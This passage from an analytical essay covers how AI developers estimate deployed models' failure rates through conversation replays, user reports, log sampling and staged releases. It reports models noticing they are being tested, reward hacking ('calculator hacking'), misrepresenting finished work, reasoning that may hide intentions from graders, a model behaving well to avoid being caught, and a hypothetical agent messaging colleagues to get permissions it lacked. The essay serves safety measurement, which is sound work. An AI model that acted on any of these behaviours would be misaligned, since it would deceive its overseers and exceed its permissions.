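Such an error can arise because the simulated setting differs from the real product, or because people use the new model for different things. To separate these causes, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the user messages were then the same as in real use, so any remaining error had to come from the setting or from chance. The difference between this replay and the original forecast, which used GPT-5.2's conversations, shows the effect of the change in what people used the model for.

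As a hypothetical example, suppose the forecast is 4 per 100,000, the replay of the new model's own conversations gives 5, and the real rate is 20. The change in traffic then accounts for a factor of 1.25 (5/4) and the unrealistic setting for a factor of 4 (20/5), so the forecast is off by a factor of 5 (1.25 × 4). The two effects can also partly cancel, if one makes the forecast too high and the other makes it too low.

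In the real data, the setting caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect setting, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product, and they have since fixed it. A company can repair its own software more easily than it can predict its users, so this is better news than if changes in traffic had caused most of these errors. It can also reduce the traffic error by using only its latest conversations. The rates often varied more from week to week for a single model than from one model to the next, although OpenAI was also changing the system prompts during those weeks.

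### Whether the model notices

To see how much a replay resembles a test, the researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether each complete transcript came from real use or an evaluation. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the runs from traditional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. Most of the tests were recognizable from obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. The real conversations it misclassified as tests mostly came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

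A model that can recognise a test when asked doesn't necessarily think about being tested while it works. The detector identified 99.9% of the runs on AIME, a mathematics exam, as tests, but GPT-5.2's reasoning there mentioned grading or oversight only 1.5% of the time. That share was 62% in alignment tests for scheming and 76% in those for reward hacking (getting a good score by cheating), compared with 0.12% in real conversations and 0.08% in replayed ones. The detector's figure of nearly 100% therefore exaggerates how often awareness could distort a test, but on every measure the replays were far closer to real use than the alignment tests were.

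### Replaying the work of coding agents

Replaying a chat is fairly easy because most of what the model needs is in the text. A coding agent's session is harder to replay because it may include hundreds of tool calls, and each result depends on files and services that have changed since. Letting an unreleased model run commands on live systems could also cause the damage that the developer wants to predict.

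OpenAI instead has a second language model simulate the tools' responses. To keep them realistic, this model has access to the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of earlier tool results, and read-only versions of network services. Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's staff. A judge model was shown a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulating model had none of the extra material, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it. Random guessing would give 50%.

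OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) applies the method to 54,218 coding tasks from inside the company. Graders flagged 34 of GPT-6 Astra's replays and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's for acts that a reasonable user would strongly object to, or worse. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of its replays, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. The original sessions came from a mixture of models, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. OpenAI puts more weight on the judge, which mistook the simulated version for the real one 42.6% of the time. When OpenAI left out every task on which either model had shown awareness of being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

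That check covers only awareness that a model puts into words. The graders judge misbehaviour partly from the model's reasoning, and the same card reports that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. The graders could therefore have missed some of Astra's misbehaviour, which would make the improvement look larger than it is. OpenAI's other tests also found Astra better behaved, so a real improvement is likely, but its size is uncertain.

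### Replaying public conversations

Researchers without access to OpenAI's conversations can use WildChat, a public collection of about a million chats from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users agreed to publication in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these chats with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The failure rates they predicted from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Predictions from WildChat also correctly identified which of two models would do better in a category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

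*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) studied five OpenAI models and found a correlation of 0.65 between the rates from the WildChat replays and the real rates. The replays produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the real rate, although none of the original chats could have contained it. Outsiders usually can't read a commercial model's raw reasoning, so Sheahan and Carroll repeated the grading without it. The average error for misaligned behaviour rose only from 3.6 to 4.0, but it roughly tripled for hiding uncertainty, which is hard to judge without knowing what the model thought.

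WildChat works badly for predicting failures that involve tools and long tasks. In the six categories most closely related to such work, errors were about 37 times as large as in the rest. About two thirds of the sampled chats contain only one or two user messages, and 3% consist only of a greeting.

Even so, outsiders can use WildChat to estimate roughly how often a chatbot fails in ordinary conversation, and to compare companies' models on the same conversations. Sheahan and Carroll did this for 15 models from four companies, with an OpenAI model as the judge. Their ranking was almost identical to the one in published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for automated alignment tests, for the 11 models that appeared in both. They acknowledge that their judge may favour OpenAI's models. A second judge gave nearly the same ranking, but it was also from OpenAI. Nobody has yet shown that WildChat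 predicts the real failure rates of another company's models, which would require that company to compare the results with its own traffic.

### The forecasts for GPT-5.6

In July 2026, OpenAI used the method in its system card for GPT-5.6. It replayed ChatGPT conversations from GPT-5.5 using GPT-5.6 Sol and, for comparison, GPT-5.5 itself. Any fixed bias in the simulation should affect both replays and mostly cancel out when they are compared, which addresses one of the weaknesses in the GPT-5.4 forecasts.

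OpenAI predicted that Sol would produce about as much forbidden content as before, with two statistically significant changes. Sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and bad responses on mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI also expected Sol to hide uncertainty about 10% less often and to misrepresent finished work about 30% less often. The replays contained no calculator hacking, and the audit found no new kind of misalignment. OpenAI counted a change as significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 10% of the time, and did not adjust for the number of categories. With 20 categories, about two such changes would appear by chance, so one or two of these four may not be real.

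As of December 2026, OpenAI does not seem to have published how these forecasts turned out. It had also made forecasts for GPT-5.5, but said in the July card that it could not check them fairly because the simulation had changed too much in the meantime. It promised to make such checks a priority. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update that put a new version of Sol into ChatGPT, has no section on deployment simulation. In the September card for GPT-6 Astra, the part on the method covers coding tasks inside the company. The July version of Sol handled ChatGPT traffic for four weeks before it was replaced in August. That should be enough for a comparison, since the GPT-5.4 study measured outcomes over two weeks.

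One prediction has partial support. In replays of coding work at OpenAI, Sol took seriously objectionable actions more often than GPT-5.5 did, and OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored its staff's real use. This check was weaker than the one for GPT-5.4 because some of the replayed sessions came from an earlier version of Sol.

The August update also includes a case in which an ordinary test and real use gave different results. On simulated conversations about self-harm, the new Sol gave acceptable responses 90.1% of the time, down from 96.7% for the model it replaced. But in experiments with real users, OpenAI saw no increase in bad responses. It said it would keep monitoring and investigate the difference.

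### What a replay can miss

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviors that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. By the rule of three, even 200,000 replies without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate of 1.5 per 100,000. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a million replays. Developers could oversample risky conversations and then correct for the oversampling, but Williams and colleagues have not yet done so. For the most serious harms, they still recommend tests that deliberately provoke the failure.

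Old conversations also can't show what people will do with abilities that the old model lacked. The GPT-5 models followed one another within months and did similar things, so the small traffic error in the study is weak evidence of how large the error would be for a release that changes how people work. Because the old model wrote the earlier replies in each conversation, a replay may also miss problems that develop gradually between a user and the new model.

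A forecast can match the outcome and still miscount failures, because the same graders produce both numbers. If a grader misses half of all harassment, the forecast and the rate measured after release will both be half the true rate, and the error, measured as a ratio, will still be 1. OpenAI had validated most of its graders for earlier system cards. To detect deception, however, the graders rely on the model's reasoning to show what it intends, and Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intentions.

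The developer also has the best data. Outsiders can see what OpenAI predicted for GPT-5.4 because it registered its forecasts, but only OpenAI can read the conversations and count the failures.

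## How far a report should move an estimate

People outside a company usually can't count a model's failures, but they can report the ones they see. The company often hears about a problem from a user before it has counted any failures itself. How far such a report should move an estimate depends on how likely the report would be if the risk is real, compared with how likely it would be if it isn't.

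### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule turns that comparison into arithmetic. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 10%, for example, is odds of 1 to 9. The rule is

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio.

*Calculating the Likelihood Ratio for Multiple Pieces of Evidence* (Fenton and Neil, 2021) defines the likelihood ratio as how probable the evidence would be if a hypothesis were right, divided by how probable it would be if that hypothesis were wrong. Forensic experts use it to explain how strongly a DNA match points to a suspect.

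Suppose the company with the coding agent thinks there is a 10% chance that a bug sometimes keeps the confirmation prompt from appearing. A user then complains that files vanished without a prompt. If the bug exists, the company had a 90% chance of receiving such a complaint in the first week. If it doesn't, the chance was still 30%, because some people click through a prompt and forget it. The likelihood ratio is 90/30 = 3, so the odds of a bug rise from 1:9 to 3:9, and the probability rises from 10% to 25%.

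Now suppose the user attaches a session record that shows the deletion and no prompt. The company might have a 50% chance of receiving such a record if the bug exists, and a 1% chance if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is then 50, and the probability that the bug exists rises from 10% to 85%. Someone who had started at 2% could agree on that ratio and would end at about 50%.

The number of users also matters. With ten million users, somebody will complain about vanished files whether or not there is a bug. The probability of a complaint is close to 100% either way, so the ratio is close to 1 and the mere existence of a complaint should hardly move the estimate. The company has to look at the details of the complaints, or at how many there are.

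### From a number of reports to a failure rate

The number of reports depends on three things:

expected reports = failure rate × exposure × reporting rate.

Suppose a company's tests found 2 failures in 20,000 sessions, or 100 per million. After release, it receives 40 reports from 5 million sessions, or 8 per million. How far those reports should move the company's estimate depends on the reporting rate, which is the share of real failures that someone reports.

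| Share of failures that users report | Failures in 5 million sessions | Failures per million sessions | Compared with the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40 | 8 | about a twelfth |
| 8% | 500 | 100 | the same |
| 4% | 1,000 | 200 | twice as many |
| 1% | 4,000 | 800 | eight times as many |

More reports of the same kind don't solve the problem, as Bradshaw and Blei (2024) explain in *A Bayesian Model of Underreporting for Sexual Assault on College Campuses*. Statisticians usually assume that the true number of events follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of independent events, with average λ. If people report each event with probability p, the number of reports follows a Poisson distribution with average λp. Every pair of values for λ and p with the same product fits the reports equally well, so more reports make the estimate of λp more precise but can't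 separate λ from p.

US universities must publish how many sexual assaults people report to them each year. Between 2014 and 2018, the total grew by nearly 50% while the number of students barely changed. Either there were more assaults or more students came forward, and a university should respond very differently to each. To distinguish between these explanations, Bradshaw and Blei used a national survey that also asks people about crimes they never reported to the police. Their results suggest that the reporting rate was rising.

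Reporting rates in other fields differ too much to borrow one for AI. A study cited in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* estimated that the US aviation regulator receives reports of 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* quotes an estimate of 5% to 10% for side effects of medicines. Even life-threatening reactions can go unreported. According to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, a review, the Canadian monitoring programme received reports of only 4% of 674 cases of one such skin reaction. The company's 40 reports would imply about 9 failures per million sessions at a reporting rate of 91%, and about 200 at a rate of 4%.

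The company's own tests narrow the range a little. Two failures in 20,000 sessions are compatible with true rates from about 12 to 361 per million (a 95% interval). If the true rate is in that interval, users reported between 2% and 66% of failures. This rules out both ends of the table only if the tests resembled real use, which is one of the things the company wanted to find out.

A random sample of logs can provide an estimate of the failure rate that doesn't depend on user reports. Suppose staff draw 50,000 of the 5 million sessions at random, read them all, and find 10 failures. The estimated rate is then about 200 per million, with a 95% interval from 96 to 368. That implies roughly 1,000 failures in the 5 million sessions, of which users reported about 4%. The tests may have understated the rate by half, although their figure of 100 per million is just inside the interval. The sample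 works because staff chose sessions without regard to whether anyone had noticed a problem. A company that keeps no logs could instead question a random sample of users, much like the crime survey.

An analyst without logs or a survey can still compare two periods if the reporting rate stays the same, because it cancels out when one count is divided by the other. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) uses this method, and gives no estimate when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. It estimates how often chatbots encouraged US users who sought support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. These failures rose from about 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, but conversations about the subject tripled from 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went wrong fell from 60% to 33%.

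These figures are rough, because Mengesha and colleagues extended OpenAI's published numbers to every chatbot. When they allowed for the uncertainty, they found only a 59% probability that exposure had risen while harm per conversation had fallen. They also searched the OECD's incident database and found four people harmed in 2025. Most of the 4 million conversations presumably did not end in an injury, so 4 in 4 million is not a reporting rate. Still, the gap shows that a list of injuries is a poor guide to the number of bad conversations.

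A constant reporting rate is a strong assumption. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report every collision, which gives researchers a nearly complete record to compare with press coverage. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for 2019 to early 2025 in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*. They found a correlation of only 0.12 between the monthly number of incidents in a database built from news stories and the number of collisions that companies reported. Allowing for delays of up to six months did not raise the correlation much. The news stories were therefore almost useless for judging whether the roads were getting safer from month to month.

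### When nobody reports anything

For a Poisson distribution, the chance of receiving no reports is

exp(−failure rate × exposure × reporting rate).

Suppose the agent has a fault that wipes a whole disk in one of every million sessions, and users report 5% of these wipes. After 5 million sessions, the expected number of reports is 5 × 0.05 = 0.25, and the chance of receiving none is exp(−0.25), or 78%. Someone who initially gave the fault a 50% chance of existing should lower that only to 44%. After 500 million sessions, the expected number is 25, and the chance of receiving none is about 1 in 70 billion. A lack of reports would then be overwhelming evidence that the fault is rarer than one in a million, if the 5% reporting rate is right.

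Exposure can be multiplied by the reporting rate, so five million sessions with 5% reporting provide as much evidence as 250,000 closely watched sessions. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the failure rate is then 12 per million if no failures are reported. When the reporting rate is zero, the sessions provide no evidence, however many there are.

*A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) explains when the saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is wrong. If someone has looked for evidence that they would be more likely to find if a hypothesis were true, failing to find it counts against the hypothesis. Someone who checks the snow around a cabin and sees no bear tracks has some reason to think that no bear came, but someone who never looks outside has no such reason. The absence of known side effects is likewise not reassuring if no one has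 studied them.

Stephens adds that looking for bear tracks doesn't help if a friend at the cabin likes to cover them up, because clean snow is then equally likely with or without a bear. Deliberate misuse of AI is often like this. Mengesha and colleagues point out that attackers don't announce themselves and that failed attacks go unreported, and they could not classify the trend in either cyberattacks or deepfake scams. METR's inference that OpenAI would have noticed worse behaviour in GPT-5.6 Sol also relies on an absence of evidence, and it is weaker the better a model is at hiding its behaviour.

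Even if everyone is honest and attentive, three months without reports are no evidence about a harm that takes a year to develop. Reports can also be late. In the news-based database that Abraham and colleagues used, the average delay for self-driving incidents was 170 days. If only a fifth of the eventual reports arrive in the first month, the company should use a fifth of the usual reporting rate when it interprets that month's silence. Harms spread thinly over many people may never produce a report, because no single user can tell that anything unusual has happened. A chatbot that made millions of people slightly worse at judging medical advice would be an example.

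When a model may be hiding its misbehaviour, a lack of reported misbehaviour is only weak evidence of safety, but it is not evidence of danger. The essay *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* criticises the argument that a hidden "Fifth Column" of enemy supporters must exist because nobody had seen any sabotage. Such a group might well delay its sabotage, but a country without one is even more likely to see none, so the absence of sabotage lowers the probability of a hidden group, if only slightly. Someone who fears that a model is hiding its misbehaviour needs other grounds, such as signs that it has hidden something before.

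### Copies, clusters and publicity

So far the arithmetic has treated each report as independent. Ten independent complaints with a likelihood ratio of 3 each would multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, but ten posts repeating one person's complaint would multiply them only by 3. In practice, many reports may not be separate cases. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD database, they first found 77 matching entries for 2025, but only three cases remained after they removed duplicates and entries that combined many stories into one.

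Genuine reports can still share a cause. If the company's 40 reports came from 40 unrelated customers, the expected number of reports could plausibly be anywhere from 29 to 54. If they came from four customers, each with a script that hit the same bug ten times, the company has observed only four independent events, and the plausible range widens to about 11 to 102. The best estimate is still 40, but the company should be much less sure of it.

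The one good use of repeat reports is to estimate how readily people report a problem. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022) did this in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, using calls to city authorities about problems such as damaged street trees. Once the first call has shown that a problem exists, the rate of later calls can be measured. If 20 fallen trees lie in the street for a total of 100 days after the first call, and people call another 50 times, the reporting rate is one call every two days per tree. The first call about a newly fallen tree would then come after about two days, on average. Liu and colleagues found that some neighbourhoods reported problems three times as fast as others, and that people reported dangerous problems faster. The method could work for an AI failure that many people can see, such as a fault in a public search feature,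 but not for one in a private session with a single witness.

Publicity changes the reporting rate suddenly. In 2017, New Zealand moved 45,000 patients to a different generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding* (MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie, 2020) found that the national monitoring centre received an average of 6 reports of adverse reactions a month before any news coverage, about 26 after newspaper stories and 79 during a series of television reports. The rate later fell back. Reports of suicidal thoughts, which the television stories mentioned, rose from 0.4 to 24 a month. The drug did not change during this period. In France, patients reported about 32,000 adverse effects in 2017, when a new formula of the thyroid drug Levothyrox came out amid wide coverage. These made up 42% of the country's reports for the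 year, according to *Monitoring Adverse Drug Events in Web Forums*, and researchers found no pharmacological explanation.

MacKrill and colleagues attribute much of the New Zealand increase to the nocebo effect, in which people who expect side effects feel them or blame the drug for ordinary symptoms. Publicity may therefore have increased the number of symptoms as well as the share that people reported. Similarly, a viral post about a chatbot's strange answer can lead some users to report answers they would once have ignored and others to try to provoke the same answer.

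A company should keep the reports that follow a news story and sort them by when the failure happened. Suppose that, after coverage of the deleted files, 300 more customers describe losses from before the coverage, and the company confirms them. It had received 40 reports for that period and now knows of 340 failures, so at most 12% of failures had been reported. Reports of later failures are harder to interpret, and the company would do better to take a new sample of its logs.

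### Near misses

Serious harms are often too rare to give a reliable rate, so near misses are useful evidence. If the confirmation prompt stops 80% of wrongful deletions, there are five attempts for every loss, and a company that records the attempts has five times as many events for estimating how often the agent tries to delete something it shouldn't. If the prompt stopped 99.9%, the company would have a thousand times as many. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends logging failures that are caught before they take effect, because this separates the chance of a failure from the chance that a failure does harm. Aviation has long had a confidential system for such reports, but the practice is less standardised in healthcare AI and content moderation.

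A near miss can raise one part of an estimate and lower another. Suppose the logs show that an agent attempted 100 deletions and a confirmation prompt stopped every one. The agent clearly has the tendency, but the safeguard looks better than the company had assumed, since the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 3% on the share of attempts that get through. The company still has to check why each attempt failed. If the prompt failed and a user happened to notice and stop the agent, the company should count that case as a failure of the safeguard.

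The ratio between near misses and harms also applies to only one kind of failure. A thousand blocked deletions would provide no evidence about whether the agent helps people build weapons. Collecting everything also has drawbacks. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues warn in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that overly broad or vague reporting requirements can discourage people from taking part or swamp the system with poor reports.

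### Carrying evidence over to an updated model

When the company releases a new version of the agent, it has to decide how much weight to give evidence from the old one. One common method is to count the old data at a fraction of its original weight. The old version's log sample had 10 failures in 50,000 sessions. Suppose a first sample for the new version has none in 20,000. If the old data keeps its full weight, the estimate is 10 in 70,000, or 143 per million. At a tenth of the weight, the old sample counts as 1 failure in 5,000 sessions, and the estimate is 1 in 25,000, or 40 per million. If the old data gets no weight, the company knows only that the rate is probably below 150 per million.

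The choice of weight is a judgement, but the data can help. If the failure rate were still 200 per million, the chance of seeing no failures in a sample of 20,000 would be exp(−4), or about 2%. The new version is therefore probably better, and giving the older data full weight would be a mistake. The weight also depends on what the company changed. The evidence about how often the agent attempts a deletion still applies in full if the company only rewrote the confirmation prompt, but little of it applies if the company replaced the underlying model.

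Abraham and colleagues assume that a self-driving car company avoids making its cars more dangerous, so old evidence remains a fair guide while the cars drive in the same places. That assumption is less reliable for language models. Calculator hacking became about three times as common in ChatGPT between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, although OpenAI presumably wanted less of it.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes a more cautious approach used by engineers who certify safety-critical software. The assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, considers every starting probability consistent with those beliefs, and uses the one that leads to the most pessimistic conclusion. Researchers have applied this approach to software that replaces an older system or moves to a new environment. An AI company using it would let an old failure increase its concern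 more readily than it would let an old success increase its confidence. The resulting estimate can be too pessimistic, but the company can correct it with a few weeks of new data.

### Failures that nobody foresaw

Some reports concern a kind of failure that wasn't on the company's list at all. The company should add it, but it should also ask what else the list is missing. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give the reasoning. An assessment that puts a risk at one in a billion gives the probability of the catastrophe if its argument is sound. Writing X for the catastrophe and A for "the argument is sound", the full probability is

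P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a published argument puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the possibility of a flaw adds one in a million to the risk, a thousand times the published estimate. Ord and colleagues think the chance of a flaw may be even higher. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if they checked all of them as strictly as the leading journals do. The flaw can be in the background theory, the model of the particular problem, or the calculations.

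An unforeseen failure makes it more likely that the risk assessment is flawed. Suppose the coding-agent company has put the yearly risk of a major break-in by its agent at 1 in 100,000, but sees a 2% chance that the assessment is badly flawed, in which case the risk would be 1 in 100. Taking both possibilities into account, the risk is about 1 in 4,800. Then users discover that the agent has been messaging their colleagues to get permissions it lacked, which nobody had predicted. Such a surprise had a 60% chance of happening if the assessment was flawed and a 5% chance if it was sound, a likelihood ratio of 12. The probability of a flaw therefore rises from 2% to about 20%, and the overall risk of a break-in rises to about 1 in 500, roughly nine times the earlier estimate, even though nobody has reported a break-in.

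Ord and colleagues point out that extra uncertainty can raise an estimate near zero much more than it can lower it, because there is almost no room below. Their remedy is to add a second argument that doesn't share the first one's assumptions, since the two are less likely to both be wrong than either is alone. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) applies the pessimistic approach to the statistical model too, so that the conclusion doesn't depend on tests being independent.

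How far the doubt should spread depends on what the assessments have in common. The messages to colleagues cast doubt on any estimate that assumed the agent would stay within its permissions, but much less on an estimate of how often it gives wrong tax advice. Anthropic reasoned in roughly this way when it raised its rating for misaligned models in August and attributed the change to greater uncertainty.

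Not every developer has a procedure for this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that Google DeepMind had committed to updating its list of risk areas at least once a year. But its framework did not describe how a new risk discovered after release would lead the company to redo its analysis.

### When to act

A better estimate doesn't by itself tell a company what to do. Let p be the probability that a danger is real, F the cost of a false alarm, and M the cost of missing a real danger. If the company acts, its expected loss is (1 − p) × F. If it waits, its expected loss is p × M. Acting is better when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means when

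p > F/(F + M).

Suppose withdrawing the coding agent for a week would cost $250,000, and leaving a faulty prompt in place would cost customers $1 million. The threshold for withdrawing the agent is 250,000/1,250,000, or 20%. At the original 10%, the company should leave it running. The first bare complaint raised the probability to 25%, which is enough to withdraw the agent even though the bug probably doesn't exist.

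If missing a real danger is a hundred times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for acting on a warning is a probability of about 1%. If it is a million times as bad, the threshold is about one in a million. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that people who dismiss warnings about advanced AI tend to overlook this. He quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who contrasts emergency rooms with criminal courts. Doctors accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, whereas courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Both are right because their mistakes have different consequences.

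Irreversible harm lowers the threshold because it removes the benefit of waiting. If customers can restore lost files from backups, a company that wrongly waits a week leaves them with another week of files to restore, but it gains better evidence. If the files are gone for good, that evidence can't help undo the loss, so M is much larger. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* launched in 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could make the seals in its boosters fail. Managers overruled them, and the shuttle exploded, killing all seven people aboard. If the warning had been a false alarm, heeding it would have delayed the launch.

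One objection is that a low enough threshold would forbid everything, since anyone can describe a disaster so large that even a tiny probability seems to justify action. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. Price replies that decision-makers have to rely on the expertise of those who raise the alarm, and that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. This answers the objection when a warning has some evidence behind it. The formula is little help with a probability like one in a billion, because nobody can estimate such a number well enough to compare it with a threshold.

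A company also has options besides withdrawing a product or doing nothing, and each has its own threshold. If searching the logs costs $5,000 and would catch the faulty prompt in time, the threshold for a search is about 0.5%. The company should therefore have searched when its estimate was 10%, before anyone complained.

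## Releasing in stages to learn from limited use

A developer can limit the harm from a wrong risk estimate by releasing the model in stages to successively larger groups, so that problems appear while few people are exposed. This works as an experiment only if the developer decides beforehand who gets access, what it will measure, and which result would stop the next stage, since otherwise it can always find a reason to continue.

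Suppose the company with the coding agent will widen access only if it can be 95% confident that the agent deletes the wrong files in fewer than 5 of every 100,000 sessions. It expects 2 such deletions per 100,000 sessions, because the agent attempts 10 and the confirmation prompt stops 80% of them. In a stage of 200,000 sessions, the company can then accept at most 4 deletions. It also expects 4, so an agent as good as the company thinks would still exceed the limit 37% of the time. In a stage of 500,000 sessions, the limit rises to 16 and the expected number to 10, so the same agent would exceed the limit only 3% of the time. But a larger stage does more damage if the agent is bad. At 5 deletions per 100,000 sessions, customers would lose files 25 times instead of 10.

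The company also has to find out about the deletions. If it relies on complaints and customers report only 5% of cases, even 500,000 sessions without a complaint would leave an upper bound of 12 deletions per 100,000 sessions, so no result could satisfy the company's rule.

### The comparison with drug trials

Drug companies have long tested drugs in stages. A phase 1 trial usually gives the drug to 20 to 100 people to find a safe dose. Phase 2 involves up to several hundred patients, and phase 3 typically involves 300 to 3,000. Each trial has a written plan, most of the later ones have a comparison group, and a regulator decides whether the drug goes on sale. An AI developer usually decides for itself whether to release a model, and it may change the model or its safeguards between stages, whereas a drug company that changed its drug would have to repeat some of its tests.

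Even so, trials miss many safety problems. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration Between 2001 and 2010* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed 222 new drugs for a median of 11.7 years. For 71 of them (32%), a safety problem after approval led to a withdrawal, a new warning of the most serious kind, or a public safety notice. Only three were withdrawals, so most of the problems changed how doctors used a drug but didn't show that approving it was a mistake. The median time from approval to the first such event was 4.2 years. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 about seven months after GPT-5, so if a harm took four years to notice, the model that caused it would have been replaced long before.

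### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI's release of GPT-2, a model that continued any text a user gave it, was the first well-known staged release of a language model. The company feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse, so in February 2019 it published only a small version with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It then released versions with 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. Anyone could download each version, so the stages limited what people could do with the model but not how many people could use it.

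Between stages, OpenAI watched online forums for signs of misuse and gave the larger versions of GPT-2 to outside researchers. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the results. In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, people rated the credibility of the model's text at 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the largest. The small increase between the last two made OpenAI more inclined to publish the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the largest model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse.

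The survey is a good example of a result from one stage affecting the next. The lack of observed misuse deserves less weight, because a careful propagandist wouldn't discuss their work on a forum and OpenAI had no records of how people used the downloaded models.

Critics such as Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning researcher at the California Institute of Technology, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and keeping other scientists from checking its work. Some also doubted that the delay would stop anyone. In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent master's graduates, published their own copy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, more than two months before OpenAI released the original. OpenAI could reply that the delay had still given researchers several months to study detection, and that a habit of caution would matter more with later models, a point that has held up better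 than the specific fears about GPT-2.

### Claude Mythos Preview

By 2026, developers mostly controlled access through their own servers, so they could release a model to one group of users at a time. Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview to its own staff, then in April to a small group of outside customers. It never released this version to the public. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rates the risk that the model would act harmfully on its own as "very low, but higher than for previous models".

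Staff use provided some of the evidence for that rating. While developing the model, Anthropic also found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It judged these errors tolerable at this level of ability but not for much more capable models. The rating was higher mainly because Mythos Preview was much more capable than its predecessors and worked with less supervision. The update came out at the start of the outside preview, so it could include little or nothing that customers had learned. A revision three days later clarified some passages but did not change the rating.

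Because so few outsiders had access to Mythos Preview, Anthropic left the risks of outside use out of its assessment. That is reasonable for a preview, but the rating applies only to that level of access and can't simply be carried over to a wider release.

Anthropic considered evidence from earlier releases when it rated the risk of Mythos Preview. It argues that if its previous models had been pursuing dangerous goals, signs would probably have appeared during their heavy use, because those models were not good enough at hiding them. The absence of such signs suggests that its way of building models tends not to produce dangerous goals. But the company gave this argument less weight than before, because the jump in ability from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was larger than the jumps between earlier releases. It also accepts that a sufficiently capable model could behave well for many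 months to avoid being caught.

*GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the US government forced Anthropic to suspend both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all customers soon after their release in June, so access did not widen steadily. Two weeks later the government allowed Anthropic to offer Mythos 5 to about 100 companies and federal agencies, and Fable 5 returned within days. Anthropic's higher rating in August came after the disclosures about break-ins during tests and was not a result of the preview.

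### The GPT-5.6 preview

On 26 June 2026, the same day that Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 organisations approved by the US government, which had asked for the restriction. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company wanted a phased release anyway, because tests of cyber ability can't cover every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools.

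OpenAI wanted to learn whether its safeguards would limit misuse and whether legitimate users could still get their work done. When a filter flags an answer that might help with an attack, the software can pause the answer while a larger model reviews the conversation. This sometimes delays or blocks honest security research. Twenty organisations can probably reveal such false alarms quickly, because the alarms are frequent and annoy the people affected. These organisations are less useful for measuring misuse, because vetted partners are among the least likely people to attempt it. OpenAI instead relied on outside experts who kept trying to break the safeguards during the preview, and it added newly found jailbreaks to its regular tests.

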